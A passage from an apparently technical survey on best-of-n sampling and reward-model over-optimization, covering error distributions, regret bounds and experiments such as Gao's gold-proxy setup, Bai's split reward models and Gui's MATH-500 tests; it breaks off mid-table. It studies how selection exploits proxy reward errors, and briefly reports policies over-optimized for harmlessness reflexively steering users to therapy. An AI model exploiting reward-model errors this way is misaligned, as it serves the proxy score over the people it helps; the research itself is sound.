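Suppose the error's standard deviation depends on something independent of true reward, such as an unusual format that is equally common among good and bad responses. To an analyst who doesn't observe the format, the error follows a mixture of normal distributions that is the same at every level of true reward.

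Student's t distribution arises in this way. Let the error be normal with variance 1/w, where w itself varies and has a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 2/ν. The density of an error x, averaged over w, is then proportional to

∫ w^(1/2) exp(−wx²/2) × w^(ν/2 − 1) exp(−νw/2) dw

which is proportional to (ν + x²)^(−(ν+1)/2), the density of Student's t with ν degrees of freedom. Its tails are heavy because some responses have a very small w and hence a very large variance.

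Heteroscedasticity of this kind leads back to the theory of independent error, where the tail determines the limit. The slope of −log p, where p is the error density, measures how quickly larger errors become less likely. Gui and colleagues prove that, for bounded true reward, the limit of this slope as errors become large determines where best-of-n ends:

| Slope of −log p at large errors | Examples | Limit of V(n) |
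|---|---|---|
| Grows without bound | Normal | Best level of true reward |
| Approaches a positive constant λ | Laplace, logistic | A plateau between the average and the best |
| Approaches zero | Student's t, log-normal | Average true reward, as with random selection |

The plateau equals E[R exp(λR)] / E[exp(λR)], the average true reward after reweighting each response by exp(λR). *Majority of the Bests* (2025) studies one such case, a true/false question with exponentially distributed noise added to the correct score. If the noise has mean 1, a language model that is right half the time levels off at 73% accuracy, as with Laplace error of the same scale, but one that is right 10% of the time reaches only 23%.

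None of the three limits is below the average true reward. In the limit, independent error with one of these tails can eliminate all the benefit of selection, but selection can do worse than random only if the error depends on quality. It is therefore useful in practice to find out what the variance depends on, because a histogram of errors pooled across quality levels could look the same whether or not the error depends on quality.

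Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for unbounded true reward in a model where the developer accepts any response that scores above a threshold. As the threshold rises, expected true reward returns to its average if the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, but grows without bound if the error tail falls faster than any exponential. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* likewise finds that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimizing a measure is useless or harmful.

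The speed of these effects varies widely. With Student's t error, the advantage over random selection eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At n = 512 this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, true reward began to fall by n = 512 at all six correlations for ν of 2.5, 3, 4 and 6, and at none for ν = 30. A higher overall correlation made the decline later and smaller. For ν = 2.5, raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the size of the fall from 0.495 to 0.296.

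### Limits that no usable n reaches

Best-of-n may approach its limit only with far more candidates than a developer would draw. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1.1 on wrong answers and 1 on right ones. By the theorem, best-of-n converges to wrong answers. But the probability that an answer is right keeps rising up to a score of about 5.8, which only one response in two million exceeds, so in practice this reward model behaves as if its variance were constant. The decline in the first table came early because the noise on wrong answers was twice as large.

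The problem is even more pronounced in the multiplicative model. If true rewards run from −1 to 1, selection converges to the best level, but if they run from −1.01 to 1, it converges to the worst. With σ₀ = 1, however, a candidate at the worst level needs a smaller error than one at the best level to reach the same score only if that score is above 202, which no candidate would ever reach. The theorem's limit is therefore a poor guide when σ has two nearly equal peaks.

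A reassuring limit can be just as far from any realistic n. Suppose half the answers are right, and nine answers in ten have errors with standard deviation 1, while the remaining tenth, chosen regardless of correctness, have errors with standard deviation 5. The far tail is still normal, so the accuracy of best-of-n must approach 100% as n grows. But while a score of 2.75 multiplies the odds of a right answer by 5.7, a score of 5 multiplies them by only 1.2. The factor then rises slowly, reaching 5.7 again only at a score of about 44, which is almost nine standard deviations out even for the noisy tenth. At any realistic n, this error therefore behaves much like a heavy-tailed one.

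Bounded true reward is a reasonable assumption for correctness, but less obviously so for human preference. If true reward is normal with variance t², very good responses can reach high scores through quality as well as error. Suppose the error variance is σ_g² for good (above-average) responses and σ_b² for poor (below-average) ones. At extreme scores, the density of good responses falls as exp(−s²/(2(t² + σ_g²))) and that of poor ones as exp(−s²/(2σ_b²)). Poor responses therefore dominate only if σ_b² is larger than t² + σ_g², whereas with bounded rewards σ_b² only has to be larger than σ_g². The same comparison explains the example with the noisy middle, where an error variance of 4 exceeds the true reward's variance of 1. If the error variance in the band were 0.9, excellent responses would dominate and true reward would grow without limit.

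Gui and colleagues also bound how much the top of the score range can affect V(n). If two reward models have the same calibration curve except in the top fraction δ of scores, their values of V(n) differ by at most nδ times the range of true reward. An error pattern confined to the top millionth of scores therefore changes the accuracy of best-of-64 by less than 0.01 percentage points. The same bound implies that results from a pool of 64 responses cannot rule out a decline at n = 1,000,000, even if V(n) rises smoothly up to n = 64.

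## Theory when the error depends on distance from the training data

A reward model may also make larger errors on responses that differ from its training data, whatever their quality or score. Linear regression is the simplest example, because it has an exact formula for how the error grows.

### Linear regression

Describe each response by a vector of numerical features φ, and suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ. A developer estimates the weights w by least squares, from labels that equal the true reward plus independent noise with variance s². Let Φ be the matrix with one row of features for each training response. The estimated weights miss the true ones by (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ times the vector of label noise. The error on a new response is φ times that miss, and its variance is

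Var(e) = s² φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ

With a single feature that averages zero in the training data, ΦᵀΦ is the number of training responses times the variance of the feature. Take 1,000 training responses, a feature with standard deviation 1 and label noise with standard deviation 1. The standard error is then 0.03 for a response one standard deviation from the centre and 0.16 for a response five standard deviations away. The estimated slope is slightly wrong, and the effect on the score grows in proportion to the distance. (Estimating an intercept too would raise the first figure to 0.045, but that extra error is the same for every response and cannot affect selection.)

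With several features, the standard error depends on distance relative to the spread of the training data in the same direction. If a second, uncorrelated feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the training data, moving one unit along it gives a standard error of 0.32, ten times as much as moving one unit along the first.

This growth does not by itself make best-of-n choose a worse response. The formula describes how the error at one response would vary if the developer retrained the model on new labels. Best-of-n uses one trained model, whose slope is fixed. If the true slope is 1 and the estimate is 1.03, every score is 3% too far from zero, but the ranking is still correct.

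With 100 independent normal features, 1,000 training responses, and true reward and label noise that both have standard deviation 1, the correlation between score and true reward is about 0.95. True reward and error are jointly normal across candidates, so the highest-scoring of n candidates has, on average, about 95% of the best available true reward, whatever the value of n.

### What carries over to neural reward models

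If the layers below a neural reward model's final linear layer were fixed, the formula would apply to the features they compute. Here too, training data determine the scores only along the directions in which the training responses vary, so the score of a response with an unusual combination of features depends on weights that the data hardly constrain.

Exceptionally good responses are also hard to score accurately from comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison carries information p(1 − p) about the difference between two scores, where p is the probability that people prefer the first response. This is 0.25 for an even match but 0.0066 for a gap of five points, so measuring the larger gap with the same precision takes about 38 times as many comparisons. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* notes that the comparison data needed grows exponentially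 with the maximum reward.

The assumption that the model has the right form does not carry over to reward models. Suppose the true reward is x − 0.2x², where x might be the length of an answer, which helps up to a point and then becomes tedious. Let x follow a standard normal distribution in both the training responses and the candidates. With unlimited noiseless labels, the best-fitting straight line is x − 0.2. Its error is 0.2(x² − 1), which is zero at one standard deviation and 4.8 at five. The regression formula counts only label noise, so it would give a standard error of zero at both points.

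Best-of-n now picks the candidate with the largest x. The winner's expected true reward is about 1.2 at n = 100, 1.1 at n = 1,000 and 0.9 at n = 10,000. The candidates come from the same distribution as the training data, but picking the largest x favors the tail, where training data is sparse and the line fits badly. A neural network can follow the curve much more closely where it has data, but there is no comparable formula for its error elsewhere.

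### Why a small average error guarantees little

Theorists usually summarize a reward model's accuracy by its average error on typical responses. Let ε be the root-mean-square error on responses to one prompt from the reference policy, the language model that generates the candidates. The winner of best-of-n is one of n draws from that policy. The probability that it is any particular response is therefore at most n times the reference policy's own probability of producing that response. It follows that

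mean squared error of the winner ≤ n ε²

On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.1, the winner's root-mean-square error could be as large as 0.2 at n = 4, 0.4 at n = 16 and 0.8 at n = 64. At n = 100 the bound reaches 1, the largest error possible on this scale, so it no longer limits the error.

Two reward models with ε = 0.1 have the same bound but can have very different errors under best-of-n. The first is off by 0.1 on every response, so the winner's error is 0.1 at every n. The second scores 99% of responses exactly but gives the top score of 1 to the remaining 1%, which are worthless. Best-of-10 returns a worthless response 9.6% of the time, which almost matches the bound of 10%, and best-of-100 does so 63% of the time. A test on random responses that reported only ε would give the same result for both models.

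### Coverage and the number of candidates

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used this kind of reasoning to bound how far best-of-n falls short of a better policy π*. They call the difference in expected true reward the regret. Their bounds depend on ε and on how readily the reference policy π_ref produces the responses that π* favours:

C = E[π*(y) / π_ref(y)], with the response y drawn from π*

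A large C means poor coverage. If π* always gives one answer that the reference policy gives 5% of the time, C is 20.

Huang and colleagues prove that any selection method given only the scores and the reference policy's probabilities has a regret of at least √(Cε²)/4 on some problem, so no such method can avoid a dependence on C. Intuitively, a group of responses with total probability 1/C can be better than its scores indicate by √(Cε²) without raising the average squared error above ε². A method that relies on the scores cannot identify that group.

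For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the regret is at most of the order of

C log(1/ε²)/n + √(nε²)

The first term falls as n grows, because the pool becomes more likely to contain a response as good as those from π*. The second term is the cost of selecting errors, and it comes from the factor n in the density. The two balance when n is of the order of (C log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3). Setting the unknown constants to one and dropping the logarithms gives a feel for the sizes:

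| Coverage C | Average error ε | n that minimizes the bound | Regret bound at that n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 34 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 159 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 159 | over 1 (empty) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 737 | 0.41 |

The values of n in the table illustrate scaling and are not recommendations. The best n grows by a factor of 4.6 when either the error falls tenfold or C rises tenfold. With an average error of 0.1, almost nothing is guaranteed even at the best n. Both C and ε are specific to each prompt, and a developer rarely knows either.

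### When extra candidates do harm

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can incur the regret in the second term. For every sufficiently large n, there is a problem that has good coverage but on which best-of-n has a regret of about √(nε²), up to logarithmic factors and until the regret reaches its maximum. The problem may differ for each n, so the theorem does not imply that regret grows steadily with n for any particular reward model.

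With ε = 0.1 and n = 25, a reward model can do damage by overestimating 4% of responses by 0.5, which is enough to rank them above all others. One of them then wins 64% of the time. At n = 100, overestimating 1% of responses by 1 does more damage, and it also ranks them above the good candidates.

Huang and colleagues saw both outcomes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With Mistral-7B as the reference policy and n = 8,192, accuracy was 12% lower in relative terms than with a single response under the weakest of four reward models, and 64% higher under the strongest. For one problem, with Gemma-2-2B as the reference policy, they plotted the scores of all sampled responses. Under the best reward model, the highest-scoring response was correct, so a large n was safe on that problem.

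The bounds improve if, for some constant C∞, π* is at most C∞ times as likely as the reference policy to produce any given response. The first term then falls as exp(−n/C∞), so an n of about C∞ log(1/ε) is enough. But C∞ can be far larger than C. Suppose π* behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time, and otherwise gives one excellent response that the reference policy produces once in 100,000 draws. Then C is about 11, but C∞ is about 1,000.

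When every answer is either right or wrong, a natural choice for π* is the reference policy restricted to its right answers. C and C∞ then both equal one divided by the share of right answers. If 10% are right and ε = 0.01, an n of about 46 reduces the bound to about 0.08, again ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why their pessimistic algorithm often showed no significant advantage over best-of-n on problems with checkable answers.

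Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Best-of-Majority* for problems with a single correct answer. If the reference policy gives that answer with probability 1/C, best-of-n has a large, constant regret on some problems until n exceeds C. Beyond C, the regret can grow as √(nε²). The useful range of n therefore starts around C and may not extend much further if the reward model is poor.

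None of these bounds depends on distance from the training data. They allow large errors anywhere, provided the reference policy rarely produces the affected responses. Di and colleagues connect this rarity to distance by arguing that responses that are rare under the reference policy are also rare in the training data, so the reward model has few examples of them to learn from.

That is plausible if the developer trained the reward model on responses from the same policy. It is less plausible for a public reward model trained on other models' responses, because an answer that is common under the reference policy may be unfamiliar to the reward model. A response can also be rare under the reference policy but familiar to the reward model, because any exact wording of a long answer is extremely improbable, even when the answer is ordinary in every respect that matters to the score. In their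 experiments, Di and colleagues grouped responses by final answer before counting how often each answer occurred.

### Is best-of-n optimal?

Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is suboptimal. For problems with good coverage, the best possible bound on regret is proportional to the average error ε, but the bound for best-of-n is proportional to ε^(2/3), even with the ideal n. Ignoring constants, an average error of 0.01 gives a regret bound of 0.01 in the first case and 0.046 in the second.

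*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N* reaches the opposite verdict after changing two definitions. It measures performance by win rate, the probability that the selected response is better than a random response from the reference policy, with ties counting half. It measures the reward model's error by δ, the share of random pairs that the score and the true reward order differently. (A tie under only one of them counts half.) The regret in win rate is then at most of the order of

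nδ log(1/δ) + (excess probability of π*)

The excess is the probability that π* gives to responses beyond M times their probability under the reference policy, where M = n/log(1/δ). It is zero if π* never exceeds that multiple. The paper also proves a lower bound that holds for every method, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches it up to a logarithmic factor.

The conclusion changes because performance is now measured by win rate instead of expected true reward. The earlier lower bound depends on rare responses with very high true reward, which barely affect win rate. Suppose 999 responses in 1,000 have true rewards between 0.1 and 0.2, and the last has a true reward of 1. A method that always returns the last response wins 99.95% of the time, counting ties as half. A method that always returns the best of the others wins 99.9% of the time, even though its true reward is 0.8 lower.

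The new error measure suits win rate because both use only the order of responses. It would not give best-of-n a similar guarantee under the old objective, expected true reward. The paper proves that a small δ, even with good coverage, does not guarantee a small loss of that reward. If answers are either right or wrong, win rate increases linearly with expected true reward, and the two papers agree that best-of-n is close to optimal when n is well chosen. They also agree that too large an n can do harm under either measure.

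"Optimal" here means that no other method has a much better worst-case guarantee, but the guarantee can still be useless. For example, a reward model that orders 80% of pairs correctly has δ = 0.2, so nδ reaches 1 at n = 5. By contrast, the constant-variance normal model predicts steady gains from the same accuracy.

Win rate is a sensible objective when people can only compare responses and a numerical true reward is mostly a convenience. But it treats a dangerous response and a slightly disappointing one alike if both lose to a typical response, so it is a poor guide when a few errors could be very harmful. Win rate also depends on the opponent. If the opponent is a language model other than the reference policy, the paper's bound multiplies the error term by L, the largest ratio, over all responses, of the opponent's probability of producing a response to the reference policy's.

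### Scores that depend on which responses people compared

The bounds take the reward model as given. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that the scores a reward model learns from comparisons can depend on how often each response appears in the data. This happens even with unlimited data, whenever people's preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model.

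They first prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average probability of winning against the responses in the training data. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the fitted scores rank responses by that average. Suppose people prefer X to Y 55% of the time, X to Z 60% of the time and Y to Z 90% of the time. If all three are equally common in the data, and a response compared with itself counts as 50%, Y's average is 62% and X's is 55%, so the reward model scores Y higher. If preferences stay the same but Z makes up only a tenth of the data, with X and Y sharing the rest equally, X's average is 53% and Y's is 52%, so X scores higher. The order switches when Z's share passes one seventh.

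The general proof works the same way. It starts with two responses, A and B, whose comparison the fitted model predicts wrongly. Making A more common in the data changes B's average probability of winning by an amount that the old scores predict wrongly, so the best-fitting scores must change. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the mix of responses affects only how precisely a finite dataset determines the scores.

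A group's preferences can be impossible to represent with a single set of scores even when each person's preferences are consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three people each rank three responses. Two of the three prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. Any set of scores must contradict at least one of these majority preferences.

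A reward model of the wrong form has the same weakness. The straight line fitted to a true reward of x − 0.2x² slopes upwards when the training responses are centred on x = 0. If they were centred on x = 3, with the same spread, the slope would be −0.2 and the reward model would always score shorter answers higher.

This matters for best-of-n because a large pool often contains several excellent responses, and the result depends on how the reward model ranks them. If most training comparisons involved weak responses like Z, the scores mainly reflect how reliably a response beats weak ones. Best-of-n would then return Y from any pool containing both X and Y, even though most people prefer X.

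## Experiments that control the reward model's error or how hard it is optimized

Errors at the top of the score range are hard to study because in ordinary use nobody knows every candidate's true reward. To study them, researchers have let another model define the true reward, constructed the errors themselves, or changed what a scorer reads while keeping the answers fixed. In some of these experiments, stronger selection eventually lowers the true reward, which normally distributed error with constant variance cannot cause. None of the experiments shows that larger error variance is the cause. Systematic bias explains some of the results, and either bias or larger error variance could explain others.

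### A large reward model defines the true reward

In their 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. For each pair of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Since the labels contained no noise, any error in a proxy's ranking was a failure to reproduce the gold model's ranking.

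They measured the strength of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimized policy's responses, of the log of the ratio between that policy's probability for the response and the reference policy's. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n−1)/n, which is about 3.2 at n = 64 and 10 at n = 60,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward over an average response followed

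R(d) = d(α − βd)

with constants α and β fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines while the proxy's score keeps rising, a pattern known as over-optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 to test it, and judged its predictions accurate.

The constant-variance normal model accounts for the αd term but not the βd² term. In this model, true reward is proportional to m(n), the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. The ratio m(n)/d stays between 1.29 and 1.35 from n = 4 to n = 60,000, so true reward is almost linear in d. Gao and colleagues expected the βd² term to come mainly from responses unlike the training data, but they did not test this separately.

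Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and both constants changed smoothly with size. More training data also raised true reward and reduced over-optimization, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and repeating the data didn't help. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons gave 0.655. A reference policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

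These comparisons don't show where in the score range the harmful errors lie, because a larger proxy or more data changes the errors everywhere. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal held-out loss reach the same true reward at n = 1,000, regardless of how they reached that loss. So in this setting, average accuracy may have been a fair guide to performance under heavy selection.

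The decline does show that, somewhere near the top of the range, responses with higher scores were worse on average. Normal noise of constant variance cannot cause this. Standard heavy-tailed noise can, but it would not take true reward clearly below the average. The fitted formula does predict such a fall, but only beyond four times the divergence at the peak. If true reward peaks at n = 100, that point is at an n of about 5 million. To reach it by n = 60,000, true reward would have to peak before about n = 32.

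The pattern holds on average, but not for every prompt. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small proxy scored "A sponge" highest of 10 candidates, a sentence about a tornado highest of 100, and a definition of a pothole highest of 30,000. Their gold scores were 0.48, −0.34 and 0.55, while the proxy's own score rose throughout. Gao and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to human judgement, because the gold model and the proxies may make correlated errors.

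### How much the training comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, re-examined the effect of training data, which the earlier formula had not captured cleanly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to get up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in true reward was roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

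They derive it from a model in which the true rewards of all responses are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. The data contain no information about a response that nobody compared, so its expected true reward is the average. A selection method can therefore gain only by picking from the roughly 2pM relevant responses that appear in the data. The best of these exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) in expectation. Separately, a divergence of K limits the gain to σ√(2K), whatever the data.

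In this model, enough comparisons make the order of the compared responses clear but give no information about the rest. The formula levels off and never declines because it describes the best use anyone could make of the comparisons. A real reward model also scores responses that nobody compared, and some of those scores are too high. It can also generalize from one response to a similar one, which is impossible when true rewards are independent. The good fit is evidence of diminishing returns to both data and optimization, but it does not show which responses have the large errors.

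### Two reward models trained on separate data

Bai and colleagues used human comparisons, so they had no gold score. They first checked calibration, which is whether people preferred the higher-scoring response as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. On held-out pairs, reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched the formula very well, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Because this check groups pairs by the difference between their scores, it could show good calibration overall even if the few pairs with the highest scores were badly calibrated.

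To see what happens at higher scores, they split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained language models by reinforcement learning against one reward model and used the other to evaluate them. The two reward models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust.

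Noise with constant variance would also produce a gap between the two scores. For example, the scores could be R + c + e₁ and R + c + e₂, where R is the true reward, c is an error that both models share, and e₁ and e₂ are errors specific to each model. If all four quantities are independent and normal with variance 1, selection that raises the first score by 3 points is expected to raise the second by 2 and the true reward by only 1. The gap between the scores then reveals only half of the overestimate, because both scores include the shared error. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

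In this model the gap is proportional to the score from the start. Close agreement followed by a widening gap looks more like error that grows with the score, but a proportional gap would also be hard to see early on. Plotting one score against the other would help distinguish the two, since constant-variance normal noise predicts a straight line. In either case, the experiment measures average overestimation, not how widely the errors spread around that average.

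Human ratings also failed to match the reward models' predictions as training went on, and Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the discrepancy to distribution shift. In an example of such a failure from earlier in the project, policies over-optimized for harmlessness recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range.

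The proposed remedy was to collect new comparisons from the improved policies and retrain the reward model. After retraining, its accuracy was 74% on responses from the original models, 70% on responses chosen by best-of-n and 67% on responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Either error that grows with quality or range restriction could explain this decline. Under the normal model, 74% corresponds to a correlation of 0.68 between score and human preference, and 67% to 0.51. Noise of constant size would produce both correlations if true reward varied 37% less between responses from the reinforcement-learning policies than between responses from the original models. Such a reduction is plausible because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less diverse.

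Another comparison gives better evidence that coverage of good responses matters. Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and the same number of human comparisons, about 44,000. One set of comparisons came entirely from the original models, and the other came equally from all three sources. People clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. Dataset size can't explain the benefit, but the experiment doesn't show whether the new data reduced the variance of the errors or corrected a bias.

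### Reversing the top or the bottom of the ranking

Constructing the errors by hand removes this ambiguity. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of optimizing a proxy that reverses the order of a chosen share of responses at the top or bottom of the ranking and ranks the rest correctly. They assumed true reward is uniform between 0 and 1, so expected true reward equals the win rate against a random response. The optimized policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(λ × score), where a larger λ means stronger optimization. Reversing part of the ranking doesn't change the distribution of scores, so the KL divergence at a given λ is the same for every proxy.

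They found that reversing the ranking of the top responses can look harmless under weak optimization, but the win rate collapses as optimization increases. A proxy that correctly ranks the top 10% of responses approaches the ideal win rate at moderate divergence, even if it misranks the rest. One that correctly ranks the top 40% performs close to ideally however it ranks the others.

For best-of-n, the same reversals give these win rates:

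| | No errors | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed | Bottom 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 75% | 75% | 19% |
| n = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| n = 4 | 80% | 66% | 78% | 45% |
| n = 16 | 94% | 56% | 94% | 79% |
| n = 64 | 98% | 52% | 98% | 98% |

The two proxies with half the ranking reversed have the same pairwise accuracy and distribution of errors. They differ only in where the errors are, which accounts for the whole difference between 52% and 98% at n = 64. Ranking the top correctly isn't enough at small n. The proxy in the last column does worse than random selection at n = 4 because all four candidates often come from the reversed part.

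The size of the reversed share also matters. With only the top tenth reversed, the win rate rises to 93% near n = 25 and then falls towards 90%, a decline so small that a developer might never notice it.

All responses of the same quality get the same score, so these errors have no variance at a given true reward. They are pure bias, which changes the ranking. The decline therefore shows that over-optimization can occur without changes in error variance, and normal noise of constant variance could not have caused this decline.

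Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization arises mainly from inaccuracy in the "high-reward region". This is right if the phrase means responses that the proxy scores highly, but it can mislead if it is taken to mean responses that are really good. When the calculation reverses the bottom of the ranking, the poor responses stay too low to be selected. If a proxy instead moved the worst 1% of responses to the very top, its most serious errors would be on poor responses, and best-of-64 would return one of them 47% of the time.

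### Repairing the top with rubrics

Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve accuracy among good responses. Their reward models used rubrics, lists of yes/no criteria written for each prompt. One language model wrote the criteria, another judged whether a response met them, and the score was the weighted share of criteria it met. To refine a rubric, they showed the model that wrote it two responses and asked for criteria that would tell them apart. The responses came from either a good model or a better one, which they called "great". In the fullest version, they refined the rubric with several pairs drawn from 16 responses by a range of strong models.

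They tested the accuracy of the rubrics on pairs from a stronger and a weaker model. They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning with each kind of rubric and measured how often it beat a fixed opponent:

| Refinement of the rubric | Accuracy, stronger model's responses | Accuracy, weaker model's responses | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
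| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. The great pair gave higher accuracy on the stronger model's responses, slightly lower accuracy on the weaker model's, and a better policy in all three domains. This supports the claim that distinctions among good responses matter more. The last two rows support it less clearly, because diverse pairs raised all three win rates despite slightly lower accuracy on the stronger model's responses.

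The accuracy figures don't establish that noise is larger at the top. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, and a short list of yes/no criteria often gives two good responses the same score. A rubric can therefore have an accuracy of 40% even if it is usually right when it scores the two responses differently. The stronger model's responses may also be closer to each other in quality, which would lower accuracy even if the noise had constant variance.

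That noise would not explain the results of longer training runs on health and finance. Win rates peaked early and then fell rapidly with rubrics that were unrefined or refined on a single pair. Refinement on several diverse pairs delayed the decline but did not eliminate it. The same language model wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, to keep differences in taste out of the comparison. Scores on an independent health benchmark with expert-written criteria also improved, from 0.300 without refinement to 0.351 with four great, diverse pairs.

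### Changing only what the scorer reads

Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and checked every answer. Reward models then scored the same answers with and without the question, so any difference between the resulting best-of-n curves must come from the scores.

Of the four reward models tested, only Tulu-3 8B showed a statistically supported decline in correctness, and only when the question was left out. Its best n fell from 64 with the question to 4 without it, and by n = 256 without the question, correctness was 6.0 percentage points below its peak.

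Removing the question had also changed the format, because the answer then appeared as a user message instead of an assistant reply. Gui and colleagues therefore added two controls that kept the usual format. One replaced the question with a short note that it had been omitted, and the other paired each answer with the question from a different problem. They ran both controls on Tulu and on Skywork Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the other reward models. In the table, rank accuracy is pairwise accuracy, and the next column compares the correctness of the top-scoring 1% of answers with that of all answers.

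| Reward model | Input | Rank accuracy | Top 1% minus average, points | Best n | Fall by n = 256, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Question and answer | .741 | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Tulu | Answer only | .581 | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Tulu | Question masked | .698 | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Tulu | Wrong question | .613 | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |
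| Skywork | Question and answer | .812 | +8.4 | 256 | none |
| Skywork | Answer only | .799 | +10.1 | 256 | none |
| Skywork | Question masked | .792 | +8.9 | 256 | none |
| Skywork | Wrong question | .639 | +0.5 | 8 | 2.3 (−0.3 to 4.8) |

Missing content alone doesn't explain the failure. Masking the question lowered Tulu's rank accuracy by only about 4 points, and accuracy at the top of its range stayed above average. Switching from the masked format to the answer alone lowered accuracy by another 12 points and caused the decline, so the change of format probably played a large part. The results with the wrong question are less conclusive because their intervals still allow a decline of a few points.

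Low accuracy alone doesn't explain it either. On GSM8K, Tulu's rank accuracy without the question was .569, lower than on MATH-500, but correctness fell by only 0.2 points after the peak, well within the margin of error. Skywork performed almost as well with the answer-only format as with the full input. An unfamiliar format is a form of distribution shift, but here it affected all the candidates for a problem equally, so this kind of shift cannot explain why some wrong answers outscored right ones.

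The failure extended beyond extreme scores. The best n of all those tested was 3, which suggests that the calibration curve turned down near the 75th percentile. When the question was included, the best n was 68, which corresponds to a point between the 98th and 99th percentiles.

The negative figure for the top 1% rules out both normal noise of constant variance and standard heavy-tailed noise independent of correctness, because neither would put those answers below average. Error that depends on correctness fits better, and even a weak dependence could be enough. Suppose 70% of answers are right, and scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed within each group. At a rank accuracy of .581, the top 1% would be about 3 points below average if the standard deviation were 16% larger for wrong answers.

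A systematic preference for some type of wrong answer could have the same effect, and there are signs of such a preference. Without the question, Tulu's top 1% of answers were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were 2.6 points less likely to box the final result in the usual way, whereas with the question they were 8.4 points more likely to box it. The change in format altered the kind of answer that scored highest, though Gui and colleagues caution that these associations do not identify the cause.

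## Measurements on candidate pools with checkable answers

When an answer key or unit tests can determine whether a response is correct, researchers know its true reward without having to estimate it. They can generate many responses to each problem, check them, and compare the scores a reward model gives to correct and incorrect ones. All correct responses to a problem have the same true reward, as do all incorrect ones, so differences in scores within either group come from the reward model's errors.

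### How widely the scores spread

Yano and colleagues used a public dataset of 2,878 pairs, each consisting of a problem and a language model (the generator) that produced 10,000 responses to it. The problems came from GSM8K, the MATH set of competition problems, MiniF2F (formal proofs) and CodeContests (programming). The researchers scored every response with six open reward models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: four from the Skywork series, RB2 from the Allen Institute for AI, and RAMO.

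The table gives their results for four of the reward models. Each cell lists the figure for correct responses first. Skewness is negative when the lower tail is longer than the upper one. Each reward model has its own scale, so the figures are mainly useful for comparisons within a cell.

| Problems and generator | Reward model | Mean score | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | RAMO | −2.8 / −4.0 | 0.49 / 1.4 | −1.1 / −0.97 |
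| | RB2 | 0.42 / −0.86 | 0.37 / 1.3 | −1.6 / −1.2 |
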